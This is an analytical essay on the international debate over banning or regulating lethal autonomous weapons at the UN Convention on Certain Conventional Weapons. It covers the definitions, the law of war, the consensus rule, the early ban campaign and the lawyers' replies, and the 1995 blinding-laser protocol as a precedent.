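# How the Split Between Banning and Regulating Autonomous Weapons Shaped the UN Talks, and What It Suggests for Frontier AI

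## What autonomous weapons are and how UN talks on them are decided

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Navies and air-defence units have used a few such weapons for decades, mostly against incoming missiles, and better sensors and software now let engineers build many more kinds. Campaigners, scholars and governments have disagreed since 2013 about how to respond. Ban advocates want a treaty prohibiting all autonomous weapons, regulation advocates want rules short of a ban, some binding and some voluntary, and several governments think existing law is enough. Most of the debate has taken place in Geneva among the members of a UN treaty, any one of whom can block a decision. The debate on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, is comparably divided between people who want to stop development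 and people who want to regulate it.

### Selecting and attacking

UN documents use the longer name "lethal autonomous weapons systems", or LAWS. The short definition above is close to the one the US Defense Department adopted in a 2012 directive and to that of the International Committee of the Red Cross (the Red Cross from here on), the Geneva body that promotes the law of war. Both definitions, which Sari (2026) sets side by side, are based on two functions, selecting a target and "engaging" it, the military word for attacking.

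Selection is the more important of the two. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law at Exeter, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that it distinguishes autonomous weapons from software that advises a human targeter and from homing missiles, which, however sophisticated their steering, fly to a target somebody has already picked.

Weapons can be ordered by how much they do without a person. At one end is the remotely piloted drone, whose crew on the ground finds the target and fires. *Taming Killer Robots*, by the US Air Force lawyer Adam Cook (2019), sorts the rest by the human's place in the "loop" of decisions. With a human in the loop, a person selects the target and the weapon tracks and hits it, as with laser-guided bombs and air-to-air missiles. With a human on the loop, the system can select and attack targets by itself while an operator watches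 and can cancel the attack. Cook's examples, the Phalanx gun on American warships, the Patriot battery and Israel's Iron Dome, are all defensive. With a human out of the loop, nobody can intervene during at least part of the mission.

The standard example of the last kind is Israel's Harpy, a loitering munition, which is a small aircraft that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Cook says it can fly for up to two and a half hours. Operators can launch it without knowing where any target is. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals, dives on a match, and breaks off if the radar goes silent. People decide in advance which types of enemy radar are fair targets, but which radar the Harpy hits, and when, depends on what it encounters.

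People have disagreed about where on this scale a ban should begin. Human Rights Watch, which did the most to start the call for a ban, counted as "fully autonomous" all out-of-the-loop weapons and any on-the-loop weapons with too little human supervision to be meaningful. Pentagon officials also count supervised systems such as Phalanx as autonomous, but put them in a separate category. A wider definition would make a ban cover more weapons already in service, which would give more governments reason to oppose it.

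States agreed on a common wording only on 4 September 2026. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), also by Sari, reports that the wording covers a combination of weapons and technological components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by a human operating the system. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks read out how delegates should understand the wording before it was adopted, including two points that settle many cases. The first is that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers meant it for; delegates had considered definitions by purpose and not adopted them. The second is that a commander who picks out a particular enemy formation has selected the target, whereas one who sends a weapon to look for a class of targets has left the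 selection to the machine. On that reading, Phalanx seems to fall inside the definition, at least where it can fire on crewed aircraft.

The boundaries of the definition are still unclear. Sari points out that earlier drafts required the components to be "functionally integrated", while the final text requires only that they operate together. In a network where one sensor spots a target, a computer elsewhere checks it and the nearest launcher fires, the "weapon" may be a different set of machines each time. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, goes further and would treat the targeting software itself as a weapon system. It also notes that a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days, so the American definition may also change.

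### The law that already applies

Nobody in the talks disputes that the law of war (which the UN calls international humanitarian law) governs autonomous weapons. Participants disagree about whether that law is sufficient, and their disagreement centres on a few rules.

Under the rule of distinction, attackers must tell fighters from civilians and may not use a weapon they cannot direct at a specific military target. How hard this is for a machine depends heavily on the target. An active air-defence radar can be identified by its signal. Klare (2019), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Laws of War*, describes a harder case, in which fighters arm an ordinary pickup truck and cover it with a tarpaulin. Klare thought a veteran soldier might tell it from a civilian truck but doubted that a robot would.

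The rule of proportionality forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm that is excessive in relation to the expected military gain. There is no formula for that comparison, and the answer can change within minutes if, say, a bus pulls up next to the target.

Attackers must also do everything feasible to verify that their target is a military objective. Lawyers disagree about when this must happen. The Red Cross holds that only humans can make legal judgments, so the people who activate an autonomous weapon must be satisfied at activation that every strike it might make will be lawful. It therefore calls for tight limits on target types, area and duration. Sari replies that verification concerns the particular object. Knowing that rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that an object the weapon detects is a launcher rather than a civilian van, and nobody can settle that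 before the weapon has found it. If humans had to make every such judgment at activation, Sari argues, no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the Red Cross itself does not claim. This is a good objection to the Red Cross's reasoning, but it weakens the case for the limits less, since a weapon confined to a patch of empty sea for an hour leaves much less to verify.

Finally, Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The United States never joined the protocol, though Cook notes that lawyers widely regard the duty to conduct these legal reviews as binding on all states. Türkiye, which has not joined either, told the September 2026 session that it would conduct reviews according to its own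 obligations. Each government reviews its own weapons, and no outside body checks the result. People who think existing law is enough are therefore relying a good deal on the diligence of the states that build the weapons.

### How the Convention works

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons ("the Convention") dates from 1980 and restricts weapons that cause unnecessary suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. The main treaty is a framework, and the rules on particular weapons are in separate agreements called protocols, which members attach to the treaty and which bind only the states that accept them. A 1995 protocol bans blinding lasers, and a 1996 one restricts mines and booby traps. A treaty on autonomous weapons made in this forum would be another protocol.

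Member states meet every year, usually for routine business. The 2025 meeting lasted 31 minutes and set the next year's calendar, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament monitoring project. Member states also normally hold a review conference every five years, which can set larger tasks. In 2013, the annual meeting asked its chairperson to convene informal talks on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The 2016 review conference replaced these talks with a Group of Governmental Experts ("the Group of Experts"; "GGE on LAWS" in UN papers), which has met since 2017. Despite its name, the group is made up of government delegations, and any member state may send one.

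The Group of Experts cannot make law. It works under a mandate, a paragraph in which the member states set out what it will discuss and for how long. Diplomats fight over the wording because it limits what the Group can produce. The 2023 mandate asked the Group to agree, with no member objecting, on the "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration. The phrase let governments that wanted a treaty and governments that opposed one draft the same text for three years, during 30 days of formal meetings, without settling which they were writing.

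To produce a protocol, the Group first has to agree on a report. A review conference or an annual meeting then has to turn the report into a mandate to negotiate. The negotiators have to agree on a text, and the member states have to adopt it. Each step requires consensus, which means that the Convention's members decide only when no member state objects.

That rule lets one government block or delay a decision. At the review conference of November 2026, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots ("the Campaign", a coalition of non-governmental organisations launched in 2013) counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The Convention has 128 members. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from the United States, Russia and other military powers was still enough to prevent a mandate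 for treaty negotiations. Objectors can also cause delay through procedural disputes. Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026) reports that a dispute over the rights of observers disrupted the same conference on 16 November.

The consensus rule also affects the text less visibly, long before anyone blocks it. When the Group of Experts agreed its report that September, Austria complained to a preparatory meeting that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of the meeting, includes the statement. Austria joined the consensus anyway, since the alternative was no report. Because one objection is enough to block a text, the record also seldom shows how many other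 governments would have objected if the first had stayed silent, which makes it hard to say who caused a deadlock.

The rule does give governments less reason to stay away, because they know they cannot lose a vote. Researchers at SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observe that many states may see the rule as an advantage. They also note that the Group of Experts is one of the few forums where major powers still discuss arms control, and that an agreement without the large military powers would have limited effect.

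### Ways around the veto

Each of the 193 states in the UN General Assembly has a vote, and a two-thirds majority can pass a decision over any state's objection. The Assembly passed its first resolution on autonomous weapons in 2023, which asked the Secretary-General for a report, and a second in 2024, which asked for consultations. Such resolutions do not bind governments, but the Assembly can convene a conference to write a treaty. It did this for the 2017 treaty prohibiting nuclear weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined.

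Willing states can also negotiate outside the UN under their own rules, as they did for the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines. Either route removes the veto, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, and the governments that would have blocked it in Geneva can stay out. Taylor Sullivan argues in *Laying Down the LAWS*, a 2019 post for the Council on Foreign Relations, that even a ban the main powers reject can stigmatise a weapon and change what governments feel able to defend. SIPRI's researchers worry that parallel forums may duplicate effort, produce incompatible results and weaken the large powers' commitment to any of them. The choice of forum therefore depends partly on whether one expects stigma to influence states that have not signed.

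### Two questions inside "ban or regulate"

The usual description of the dispute, as one between banning and regulating, combines two questions that governments answer separately. The first is whether an agreement would forbid all autonomous weapons, some of them, or only what is already unlawful. The second is whether it would be a treaty that binds states or only a political promise.

| What the rules forbid | By treaty | By voluntary promise, or no new text |
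|---|---|---|
| All autonomous weapons | The Campaign in 2019 | Signatories of the 2018 pledge |
| Some weapons or uses | The Red Cross; Austria | The United States (loosely) |
| Nothing new | Nobody's declared aim | Russia; Türkiye |

In 2019 the Campaign demanded a complete ban on developing, producing and using fully autonomous weapons. Sullivan cites the Campaign's own count of 28 governments supporting a ban. By 2019, 3,253 individuals and 247 organisations, including Google DeepMind, had pledged not to build such weapons. The Red Cross proposes prohibiting unpredictable systems and those that target people, and restricting the others through binding rules, a combination known as the two-part approach. Austria told the September 2026 meeting that it wanted a protocol to "draw the line between the acceptable and the unacceptable".

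The United States only roughly fits its cell. At the 2026 conference its delegates favoured voluntary norms over treaty prohibitions, and the declaration on military AI it launched in 2023 is about responsible use and does not ban any class of weapon. Russia saw no convincing argument for additional restrictions and wanted the Group of Experts to remain a forum for discussion. Türkiye would accept a document recording where states agree, as long as it never became the basis for a treaty.

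Governments could end up in the bottom-left cell by adopting a treaty that forbids almost nothing new. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a provisional draft since superseded, first prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot be used in compliance with the law of war, which that law already rules out. It uses only "should" for more demanding measures, such as confining a weapon to a defined perimeter or making sure that people can switch it off in time. Türkiye's delegate read the final report in a similar way in September 2026, saying that "must" reflected existing obligations only. Campaigners who win a treaty may therefore get less than they hoped, and a voluntary promise with real limits could restrain a cautious government more than such a treaty would. Much of the dispute over meaningful human control, the proposed requirement that people keep enough understanding of and influence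 over each use of force, is about whether a treaty would set new limits.

The later sections use this grid to place each proposal, and these are the dates they return to:

- **April 2013:** Campaigners launch the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London.
- **November 2013:** The Convention's members agree to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons.
- **December 2016:** A review conference creates the Group of Experts.
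- **2019:** The Group of Experts agrees on eleven non-binding guiding principles.
- **December 2021:** The next review conference ends without a mandate to negotiate a treaty.
- **2023:** The General Assembly passes its first resolution on autonomous weapons.
- **4 September 2026:** The Group of Experts adopts a definition and a set of draft elements by consensus.
- **21 November 2026:** A review conference gives the Group two years to write an instrument and leaves its legal form open.

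## The call for a ban and the law-of-war reply, 2009 to 2016

The demand for a ban on autonomous weapons came from a handful of academics, and for several years disarmament campaign groups showed little interest in it. In 2007 Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at Sheffield University who had never worked in advocacy, began urging governments to agree on a code of conduct. In September 2009 he founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control with Jürgen Altmann, Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow. In its mission statement, the committee asked states to discuss prohibiting the "development, deployment and use of armed autonomous unmanned systems", and at a meeting in Berlin in 2010 it called for a convention to prohibit them.

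*Targeting Lethal Weapons* (Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen, 2019), a study of six disarmament campaigns, describes the scholars' search for allies. It draws on the work of Charli Carpenter, a political scientist who had followed the issue since 2007. Carpenter found that autonomous weapons had no salience among humanitarian disarmament groups in 2009, and that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross both turned the subject down at first because it sounded like science fiction. As late as spring 2011, no non-governmental organisation had it formally on its agenda.

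Jakob Kellenberger, the president of the Red Cross, spoke cautiously about autonomous weapons in September 2011. He doubted that programmers could make a machine apply the law of war, but also asked his audience to consider how new technology might spare civilians. A planning memo circulated at Human Rights Watch from October 2011, "with no particular urgency", as Mary Wareham, who coordinated the later campaign, recalled. On 5 March 2012 Article 36, a small British group led by two veterans of the campaign against cluster bombs, publicly called for a ban, and Human Rights Watch began work on the subject soon afterwards. Seven organisations met in New York on 17 November and agreed to form a coalition. Two days later Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* (2012), a 50-page report written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic. *Losing Humanity* called for a treaty against developing,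 producing or using "fully autonomous weapons".

### Why Human Rights Watch mattered

Carpenter had long argued that Human Rights Watch and the Red Cross largely determine which weapons the wider movement takes up. Writing on the political science blog Duck of Minerva the day *Losing Humanity* appeared, Carpenter called its publication a "watershed moment." Human Rights Watch had the credibility to bring a fringe subject into the mainstream. It had also committed itself to the issue with a full report, which costs far more than a press release and suggested that it meant to lead a coalition. Finally, it had clarified the argument. Earlier critics had often confused autonomous weapons with remotely piloted drones and objected on many grounds at once. Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by the human's place in the loop and concentrated on protecting civilians, the concern most likely to reach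 military lawyers.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni and Breen doubt that Human Rights Watch was the gatekeeper. By their account it moved only after Article 36 had, because whoever starts a campaign gets to define it. Wareham told them that the organisations in New York settled the goal first and invited others to endorse it afterwards. The goal also suited the founders' skills. A campaign to regulate degrees of autonomy would have needed the technical knowledge of Sharkey's committee, whereas a ban on humanitarian grounds was what most of these organisations had already won against landmines and cluster bombs. "We don't do arms control," Wareham said. (The political scientists Elvira Rosert and Frank Sauer later criticised the Campaign for reusing that model.)

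Their evidence on timing is good. Their suggestion that campaigners pushed aside a proposal to regulate is less convincing, because the scholars' own mission statement had already raised a possible ban. Human Rights Watch seems to have taken up an existing idea and backed it with staff, contacts and a simple demand.

The Campaign launched in London on 23 April 2013. Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had already written a report on the same weapons, dated 9 April, as an independent expert reporting to the Human Rights Council. He asked every state to declare a national moratorium on testing, producing, acquiring and using them until governments had agreed on an international framework, and he left the eventual rules open. JURIST's *UN rights expert calls for ban on lethal autonomous robotics* (2013) calls this a ban in its headline but correctly describes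 a moratorium in the article.

Campaigners backed the pause anyway. In Human Rights Watch's *US: Take Lead Against Lethal Robotic Weapons* (2013), its arms director, Steve Goose, asked the United States and every other country to carry out Heyns's call. Human Rights Watch (2013) also welcomed the report in a letter to the American ambassador to the Council, and asked for a treaty requiring that a human always decide whether to use lethal force against another person. In 2013, the people most alarmed by autonomous weapons could still work together, whether they wanted a pause or a prohibition. Their main opponents were lawyers, many with ties to the armed forces.

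### The case for a ban

Ban advocates first argued from the law of war. Human Rights Watch concluded in *Losing Humanity* that fully autonomous weapons appeared "incapable of abiding by key principles" of that law. It argued that a robot could not tell a frightened civilian from an attacker because that requires understanding what the person intends. It added that compassion also protects civilians, since soldiers sometimes hold their fire even when nobody would punish them for shooting, and that a machine would remove this restraint.

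The next argument concerned blame. If a robot kills a crowd of civilians, a court might look to the soldier who switched it on, the commander who sent it or the engineer who programmed it, but none of them chose the target, and perhaps none could have foreseen the choice. Courts also cannot usefully punish a machine. Human Rights Watch's *Ban 'Killer Robots' Before It's Too Late* (2012) said that these obstacles would weaken the law's power to deter future violations. The organisation devoted a whole report, *Mind the Gap*, to the point in April 2015, a week before a UN meeting on the weapons. Bonnie Docherty, who worked on the report, said that the accountability gap "adds to the legal, moral, and technological case" for a ban, according to the news site Common Dreams (2015).

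Heyns put the moral objection briefly: "Machines lack morality and mortality." Peter Asaro, a philosopher and one of the four founders of the scholars' committee, developed it into an argument that no commander can delegate the decision to kill to a machine.

Asaro starts from how the law of war works in practice. Distinction takes more judgement than sorting people who are already either civilians or combatants, though it is often described that way. Under the Red Cross's guidance on when civilians lose their protection by joining in the fighting, somebody has to judge whether an act was likely to harm one side's military operations or protected people, whether it would do so directly, and whether it was designed to hurt one party in support of another. These judgements depend on tactics, cause and effect, and what a stranger is trying to do. The Red Cross calls its criteria guidelines,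 and Asaro thinks the word is apt because they can help a person deliberate but cannot replace that deliberation.

Asaro doubted that machines would match people at this for a long time, but he wanted an argument that would hold even if they did. He drew an analogy with courts. If a state replaced its judges and juries with a program, defendants would lose the chance to question the rules and appeal to another person's understanding, even if the program's verdicts were more accurate. Similarly, he argued, the law of war requires an attacker to consider the people an attack may kill, and a killing that no one has considered is arbitrary, whatever its result. Armies delegate authority, but each superior gives it to a human subordinate who can be responsible for using it, and still has a duty to supervise that subordinate. A machine cannot be responsible in this way, so a commander cannot hand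 it the decision.

Asaro concludes that a person must make an informed decision before each use of lethal force. If software outperformed soldiers at recognising civilians, it should advise the soldiers, who would still make the decision. He also argues that having a human somewhere in the system is not enough. A badly trained operator who approves targets as they scroll up a screen, with no time to think, would add little to what a machine could do alone. Such an operator lacks what campaigners came to call meaningful human control.

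AI researchers supplied the last argument, about arms races, in an open letter released in July 2015 by the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit focused on technological risks. More than a thousand AI and robotics researchers signed it, as did Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The signatories thought autonomous weapons were years away, not decades. They wrote that if any major military power went ahead, a global arms race was virtually inevitable, and it would end with autonomous weapons as "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow". Unlike nuclear weapons, which need rare materials and large facilities, autonomous weapons would be cheap, so they would reach black markets, dictators and warlords. The signatories thought them well suited to assassination and to killing members of one ethnic group.

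The letter differs from *Losing Humanity* in both its reasons and its proposal. The researchers wanted to ban "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which would still allow missile defence and weapons under close supervision. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, later worked on a compromise with opponents of a ban.

In a later report, Human Rights Watch argued that a total prohibition was needed because even good rules could not deal with these dangers. A rule limiting the weapons to certain places, for example, would still allow states to build them, and they might then spread to people who would ignore the rule. It would also fail to protect the dignity of soldiers the machines killed in the permitted places. Asaro expected a ban to affect investment as well. The treaties against landmines and cluster bombs had not ended their use,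 but they had made the weapons harder to sell at a profit and more embarrassing to use.

### The lawyers' reply

Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman, law professors at American University and Columbia, published the fullest early reply, *Law and Ethics for Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2013), in the same month as the Campaign's launch. They argued that weapons would become autonomous in small steps. Their example is a small armed robot that scouts for infantry in a town. At first it looks for signs of enemy weapons and alerts a soldier, who decides whether to fire. A later version fires unless the soldier vetoes the shot. A still later one fires by itself and asks for permission only when it expects civilian harm above a certain level. If the enemy then jams the radio link, the engineers have good reason to let the robot carry on alone.

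In this account, nobody decides to build a killer robot, and it is hard to pick out the step that a treaty should forbid. Anderson and Waxman predicted that states would therefore never agree on what a prohibited weapon was. They also expected that, even if states did agree, the governments most likely to build such weapons would stay out of a treaty or cheat, and that much of the underlying technology would be civilian.

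Their other main objection was that a ban might cost civilian lives. Soldiers shoot the wrong people because they are frightened, exhausted or angry, or cannot see well. Machines might identify targets more accurately and use less force, at least in some settings. Designers would not have to solve the hardest legal problems first. They could design an early weapon not to fire if it detected any person within a set distance of the target. If states also prohibited research, as Human Rights Watch wanted, nobody would find out whether these benefits were possible.

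Anderson and Waxman also answered the remaining objections. On accountability, they thought critics focused too much on criminal trials of individuals. The law of war protects people mostly through how armies plan operations and write rules of engagement, and governments can answer for those. They conceded that the moral objection "stops with a moral principle" that one either accepts or rejects. They rejected the principle, holding that what matters is whether the attacker, human or machine, reliably behaves as the law requires. Some critics had warned that weapons which spare one's own soldiers make war easier to start. Anderson and Waxman replied that anyone who refuses safer weapons for this reason is holding soldiers and civilians hostage to restrain politicians.

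They thought it a mistake to wait until the weapons existed, since by then designs would be expensive to change. They wanted lawyers to work with engineers from the research stage. They also wanted the United States to publish its principles and the way it tests weapons, agree on common standards with allies, and perhaps eventually use those standards to control exports. They suggested as a model the *Tallinn Manual*, in which legal experts set out how existing law applies to cyber warfare. They admitted that military secrecy would get in the way.

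Anderson and Waxman went further a year later in *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), written with Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli military's international law department. They accepted that some international instrument would probably be necessary eventually, perhaps a new protocol to the Convention, and perhaps one requiring every autonomous weapon to have a human override. But they argued that states should converge in practice first, because formal negotiations that start too early "tend to lock states into rigid political positions". They differed from the Campaign less over whether to have binding rules than over when to write them and how much to forbid.

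Michael Schmitt and Jeffrey Thurnher, both at the US Naval War College, focused on whether autonomous weapons were already illegal. In *Out of the Loop* (2013), they concluded that some conceivable ones would be illegal and that the law would severely limit others, but that an outright ban was "insupportable as a matter of law, policy, and operational good sense".

Their reasoning depends on a distinction between a weapon that is unlawful in itself and a lawful weapon used unlawfully. Anderson and colleagues, who rely on their analysis, say a weapon is unlawful in itself if it cannot be aimed at a particular military target, if it causes unnecessary suffering to combatants (as shells filled with glass that X-rays cannot detect would), or if its effects cannot be controlled, as with a virus. A machine does not fail any of these tests merely by selecting its own targets. Otherwise, whether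 it is lawful depends on where and how commanders use it, so a weapon lawful against submarines in the open ocean might be unlawful in a crowded city.

Schmitt and Thurnher also explained why armed forces would want the weapons. They cited an estimate that operating a Predator drone takes at least 55 people. An enemy can also jam the link between a drone and its pilot, and future combat may be too fast for people to follow. Their legal argument is persuasive, but it answers only part of the campaigners' case. Human Rights Watch wanted new law, and the fact that existing law permits a weapon is no reason to leave the law unchanged.

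Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, gave the claim about civilian protection a technical basis. Arkin proposed translating the law of war, the rules of engagement and a commander's orders into constraints that a robot's software could check. A component called an "ethical governor" would block any attack that broke them. Because a robot does not need to protect itself, it can take risks that no commander would ask of a soldier, such as waiting to be shot at before deciding that someone is hostile. Arkin's standard was the conduct of real soldiers, which is often poor. Arkin still favoured a moratorium like the one Heyns had proposed until robots could meet that standard.

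### How the arguments fare against each other

The claim that machines could never follow the law was the weakest part of the campaigners' case. Anderson and Waxman pointed out that research on autonomous decision-making was only a couple of decades old and gave no basis for such sweeping predictions. Even a reader who opposed robotic warfare commented under Carpenter's post that *Losing Humanity* was full of unsupported assertions about what machines cannot do. The reader predicted that arguing from civilian casualties would lead to codes of ethics and slow, cautious adoption of the weapons, but no global convention. That prediction has been roughly right so far. Carpenter replied that campaigners choose the part of an argument most likely to move a particular audience, and that Human Rights Watch's mandate tied it to humanitarian law.

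The civilian deaths that a ban would cause were just as hypothetical. Anderson and Waxman themselves added the words "assuming there are any such gains". Asaro replied more specifically that any software good enough to spare civilians could advise a human who made the final decision. This arrangement would preserve most of the benefit when the operator has a working link and a little time, but it fails without them, as when a ship has seconds to stop an incoming missile.

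But Asaro was willing to debate exemptions for missile defence, and Anderson and Waxman thought machines were far from ready for use in streets full of civilians. In practice, they therefore disagreed less than the word "ban" suggests, mostly about weapons that attack people, or vehicles with people inside, in places with few civilians where the enemy may cut communications.

Each side was partly right about the difficulty of drawing a line. Asaro thought that Anderson and Waxman had reversed the usual slippery-slope argument by treating a result as acceptable because people had reached it gradually. If the end of the slope is bad, that is a reason to find a principle for stopping earlier, and Asaro's principle was that a person must be meaningfully involved in each decision to kill. Anderson and colleagues replied that an outside observer could not check whether a weapon met this requirement.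 Weapons with and without a human override may have the same hardware, and a software update can turn one into the other.

This is a serious problem for any ban, and also for the override requirement they suggested themselves, which would be no easier for inspectors to verify. Their prediction that states would never agree on a definition proved wrong in September 2026, although agreement took more than twelve years and states did not agree to prohibit the weapons they had defined. The forecast that the leading military powers would resist a treaty has held up better.

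The strength of the accountability argument depends on the kind of accident. A commander who sends a robot built for desert warfare into a market is responsible under existing law, and Anderson and colleagues are right that the people who decide when to use a weapon would still make most of the legal judgements. Their answer is weaker when a properly tested weapon does something nobody could have foreseen, because the army may owe compensation but no individual did wrong. But ordinary weapons also malfunction without anyone committing a crime, so campaigners needed to show that autonomous weapons would do so much more often, and in 2013 nobody could know whether they would.

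Unlike the argument about legal competence, Asaro's argument about delegation does not depend on what machines can do, so improvements in machines cannot undermine it. But it persuades only people who accept its premise that a human must consider every death. The lawyers could fairly ask why, in that case, the law tolerates a pilot who bombs a building without seeing who is inside. Asaro would answer that the pilot, or the commander, did at least consider that building. Whether that difference is enough to justify a treaty is a moral question, and neither side had a way to change the other's mind.

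Both sides saw the danger of an arms race but drew opposite conclusions from it. Anderson and Waxman wrote that "autonomous and unlawful is easy", and worried that some state would sell a crude weapon that fired at anyone who fired at it. The researchers who signed the 2015 letter wanted a ban because of this danger, while Anderson and Waxman thought the United States and its allies should keep developing defences, since the technology was spreading through civilian industry and American restraint would not stop it. The letter's answer was that most chemists and biologists do not want to build chemical or biological weapons, which shows that a profession can help to stigmatise a weapon but not that governments would give up one they thought decisive.

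### How the talks began

Governments first debated autonomous weapons in an international forum at the Human Rights Council on 30 May 2013, according to Article 36's *States discuss UN expert report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'*. Campaigners had gone to the UN in Geneva two days earlier to prepare for the debate, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Report on outreach on the UN report on 'lethal autonomous robotics'* (2013). In November, 117 members of the Convention agreed to hold a meeting of experts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Shaking the Foundations*. The informal talks opened in May 2014, and states met again in 2015 and 2016.

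There is good evidence that campaigners put the issue on the diplomatic agenda. Four years before the 2013 decision, Carpenter had found no interest in it even among disarmament groups. No atrocity or accident in the meantime had forced governments to act, and campaigners had no victims of the weapons to bring to Geneva. Their influence is clearest in the vocabulary. Article 36 sent delegates a memo in November 2013 arguing for "meaningful human control", and Anderson and colleagues report that this had become a major theme among states by the following May, unusually soon for an advocacy group's phrase.

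Some of this would have happened anyway. The Pentagon signed its directive on autonomous weapons on 21 November 2012, two days after *Losing Humanity* came out, too soon for it to have been a response. The British defence ministry had raised the legal issues in 2011, as had Kellenberger. Heyns's report was complete before the Campaign launched. A French ambassador chaired the November 2013 meeting and steered the mandate through, and France later ruled out negotiating new law on the subject. Without any campaign, military lawyers and defence ministries would still have discussed autonomous weapons, but it is much less likely that the Convention's members would have set up talks by the end of 2013.

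The effect of demanding a ban, rather than only raising concern, is harder to establish. Only five states called for a ban at the first talks, and governments that opposed one could attend because the talks committed them to nothing. A campaign for binding regulation might have led to the same talks. But Wareham's remark about arms control suggests that Human Rights Watch would have been reluctant to lead such a campaign, and without Human Rights Watch the subject might have stayed with the scholars for some years longer. The demand for a ban probably helped to start the talks by attracting the organisations that knew how to bring them about.

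The call for a ban had won over few governments by the review conference in December 2016, when the Campaign counted 19 states in favour. Supporters and opponents could both accept the new Group of Experts, since its task was to discuss options and nobody had agreed to negotiate a treaty.

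## Blinding lasers and landmines, the bans that campaigners copied

Some of the Campaign's leaders had already won a treaty banning landmines. Mary Wareham and Jody Williams had both led the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, which received the Nobel Peace Prize in 1997, as the political scientists Horowitz and Macdonald point out in *Will Killer Robots Be Banned?* (2017). Ban advocates had a second precedent in the Convention's 1995 protocol on blinding lasers, which outlawed a weapon before any army had used it in battle. In both cases, governments that wanted new rules disagreed about how much to forbid. Those who wanted a broad rule accepted a narrow one on lasers, but on landmines they negotiated their own treaty outside the Convention.

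### Blinding lasers

Armies use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, but a laser can also burn a person's retina from up to a kilometre away. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996) reports that a few interested governments objected and most of the others thought such weapons were science fiction. Louise Doswald-Beck was a lawyer for the Red Cross, which took part in the later negotiations.

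The Red Cross then held four meetings between 1989 and 1991 to gather evidence from laser specialists, eye doctors, psychologists, lawyers and officials. Opponents of new rules said that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. Ann Peters, who attended the treaty conference for Human Rights Watch, answers in *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1996) that rifles and other conventional weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they hit, so many soldiers blinded by a laser would otherwise have recovered.

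Few governments were interested even then. The Convention's first review conference was called to deal with landmines, and Sweden had to press hard for wording that left room for a new protocol. Twenty-five countries supported a laser protocol at a preparatory meeting in January 1995. Only the United States opposed having one at all, but the conference was likely to require consensus, so American opposition alone could have stopped it.

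The United States changed sides within eight months. That spring the Chinese company Norinco advertised a portable laser that could "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes, which convinced many ministries that the danger was real. In May, Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes. The Army planned to buy one of the weapons, a rifle-mounted laser, at an expected cost of $250 million (Arkin 1995, *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*). In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defense secretary, William Perry. On 1 September, three weeks before the conference opened in Vienna, Perry prohibited lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision", meaning sight without binoculars or similar equipment. Jan Lodal, a senior Pentagon official, said blinding made many people uncomfortable "whether legal or not", and that the Pentagon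 could find no military requirement for it.

Delegates in Vienna still had to decide what to forbid. The Red Cross had proposed a general rule, "Blinding as a method of warfare is prohibited", which would have covered any weapon, as well as a soldier pointing an ordinary rangefinder at someone's eyes. Most delegations could accept a rule against using lasers to blind. The United States and Britain wanted to forbid only weapons built to blind, because they feared that soldiers who blinded someone by accident would be charged with war crimes. Germany replied that governments should worry more about soldiers being blinded than about soldiers being prosecuted.

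On 3 October a few of the states most concerned settled the central wording in private and presented it to the others as the only version possible. It prohibited weapons designed to blind people permanently and required "all feasible precautions" with other lasers. It also exempted incidental blinding, including by lasers aimed at optical equipment. The Red Cross and Austria, which supported a broad rule, still won some changes. The Red Cross persuaded delegates to state that a weapon was illegal even if blinding was only one of its functions, and Austria won a ban on transferring the weapons. Ten states also wanted a ban on production, but it failed because four objected that it would require inspections. Fifteen governments said they would have preferred a stricter protocol, but no state blocked it.

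The exemption left a gap, since a laser aimed at binoculars blinds the person holding them without damaging the binoculars. That November an Army legal memorandum went further, arguing that the protocol outlawed only mass blinding and that a soldier could still blind an individual enemy. Perry rejected this reading in May 1996, after two members of Congress complained. The Pentagon had already cancelled the rifle-mounted laser the day before the conference adopted the protocol, and Norinco seemed to have withdrawn its own. In 1996, Doswald-Beck thought that governments were following the aim of the ban rather than its exact words.

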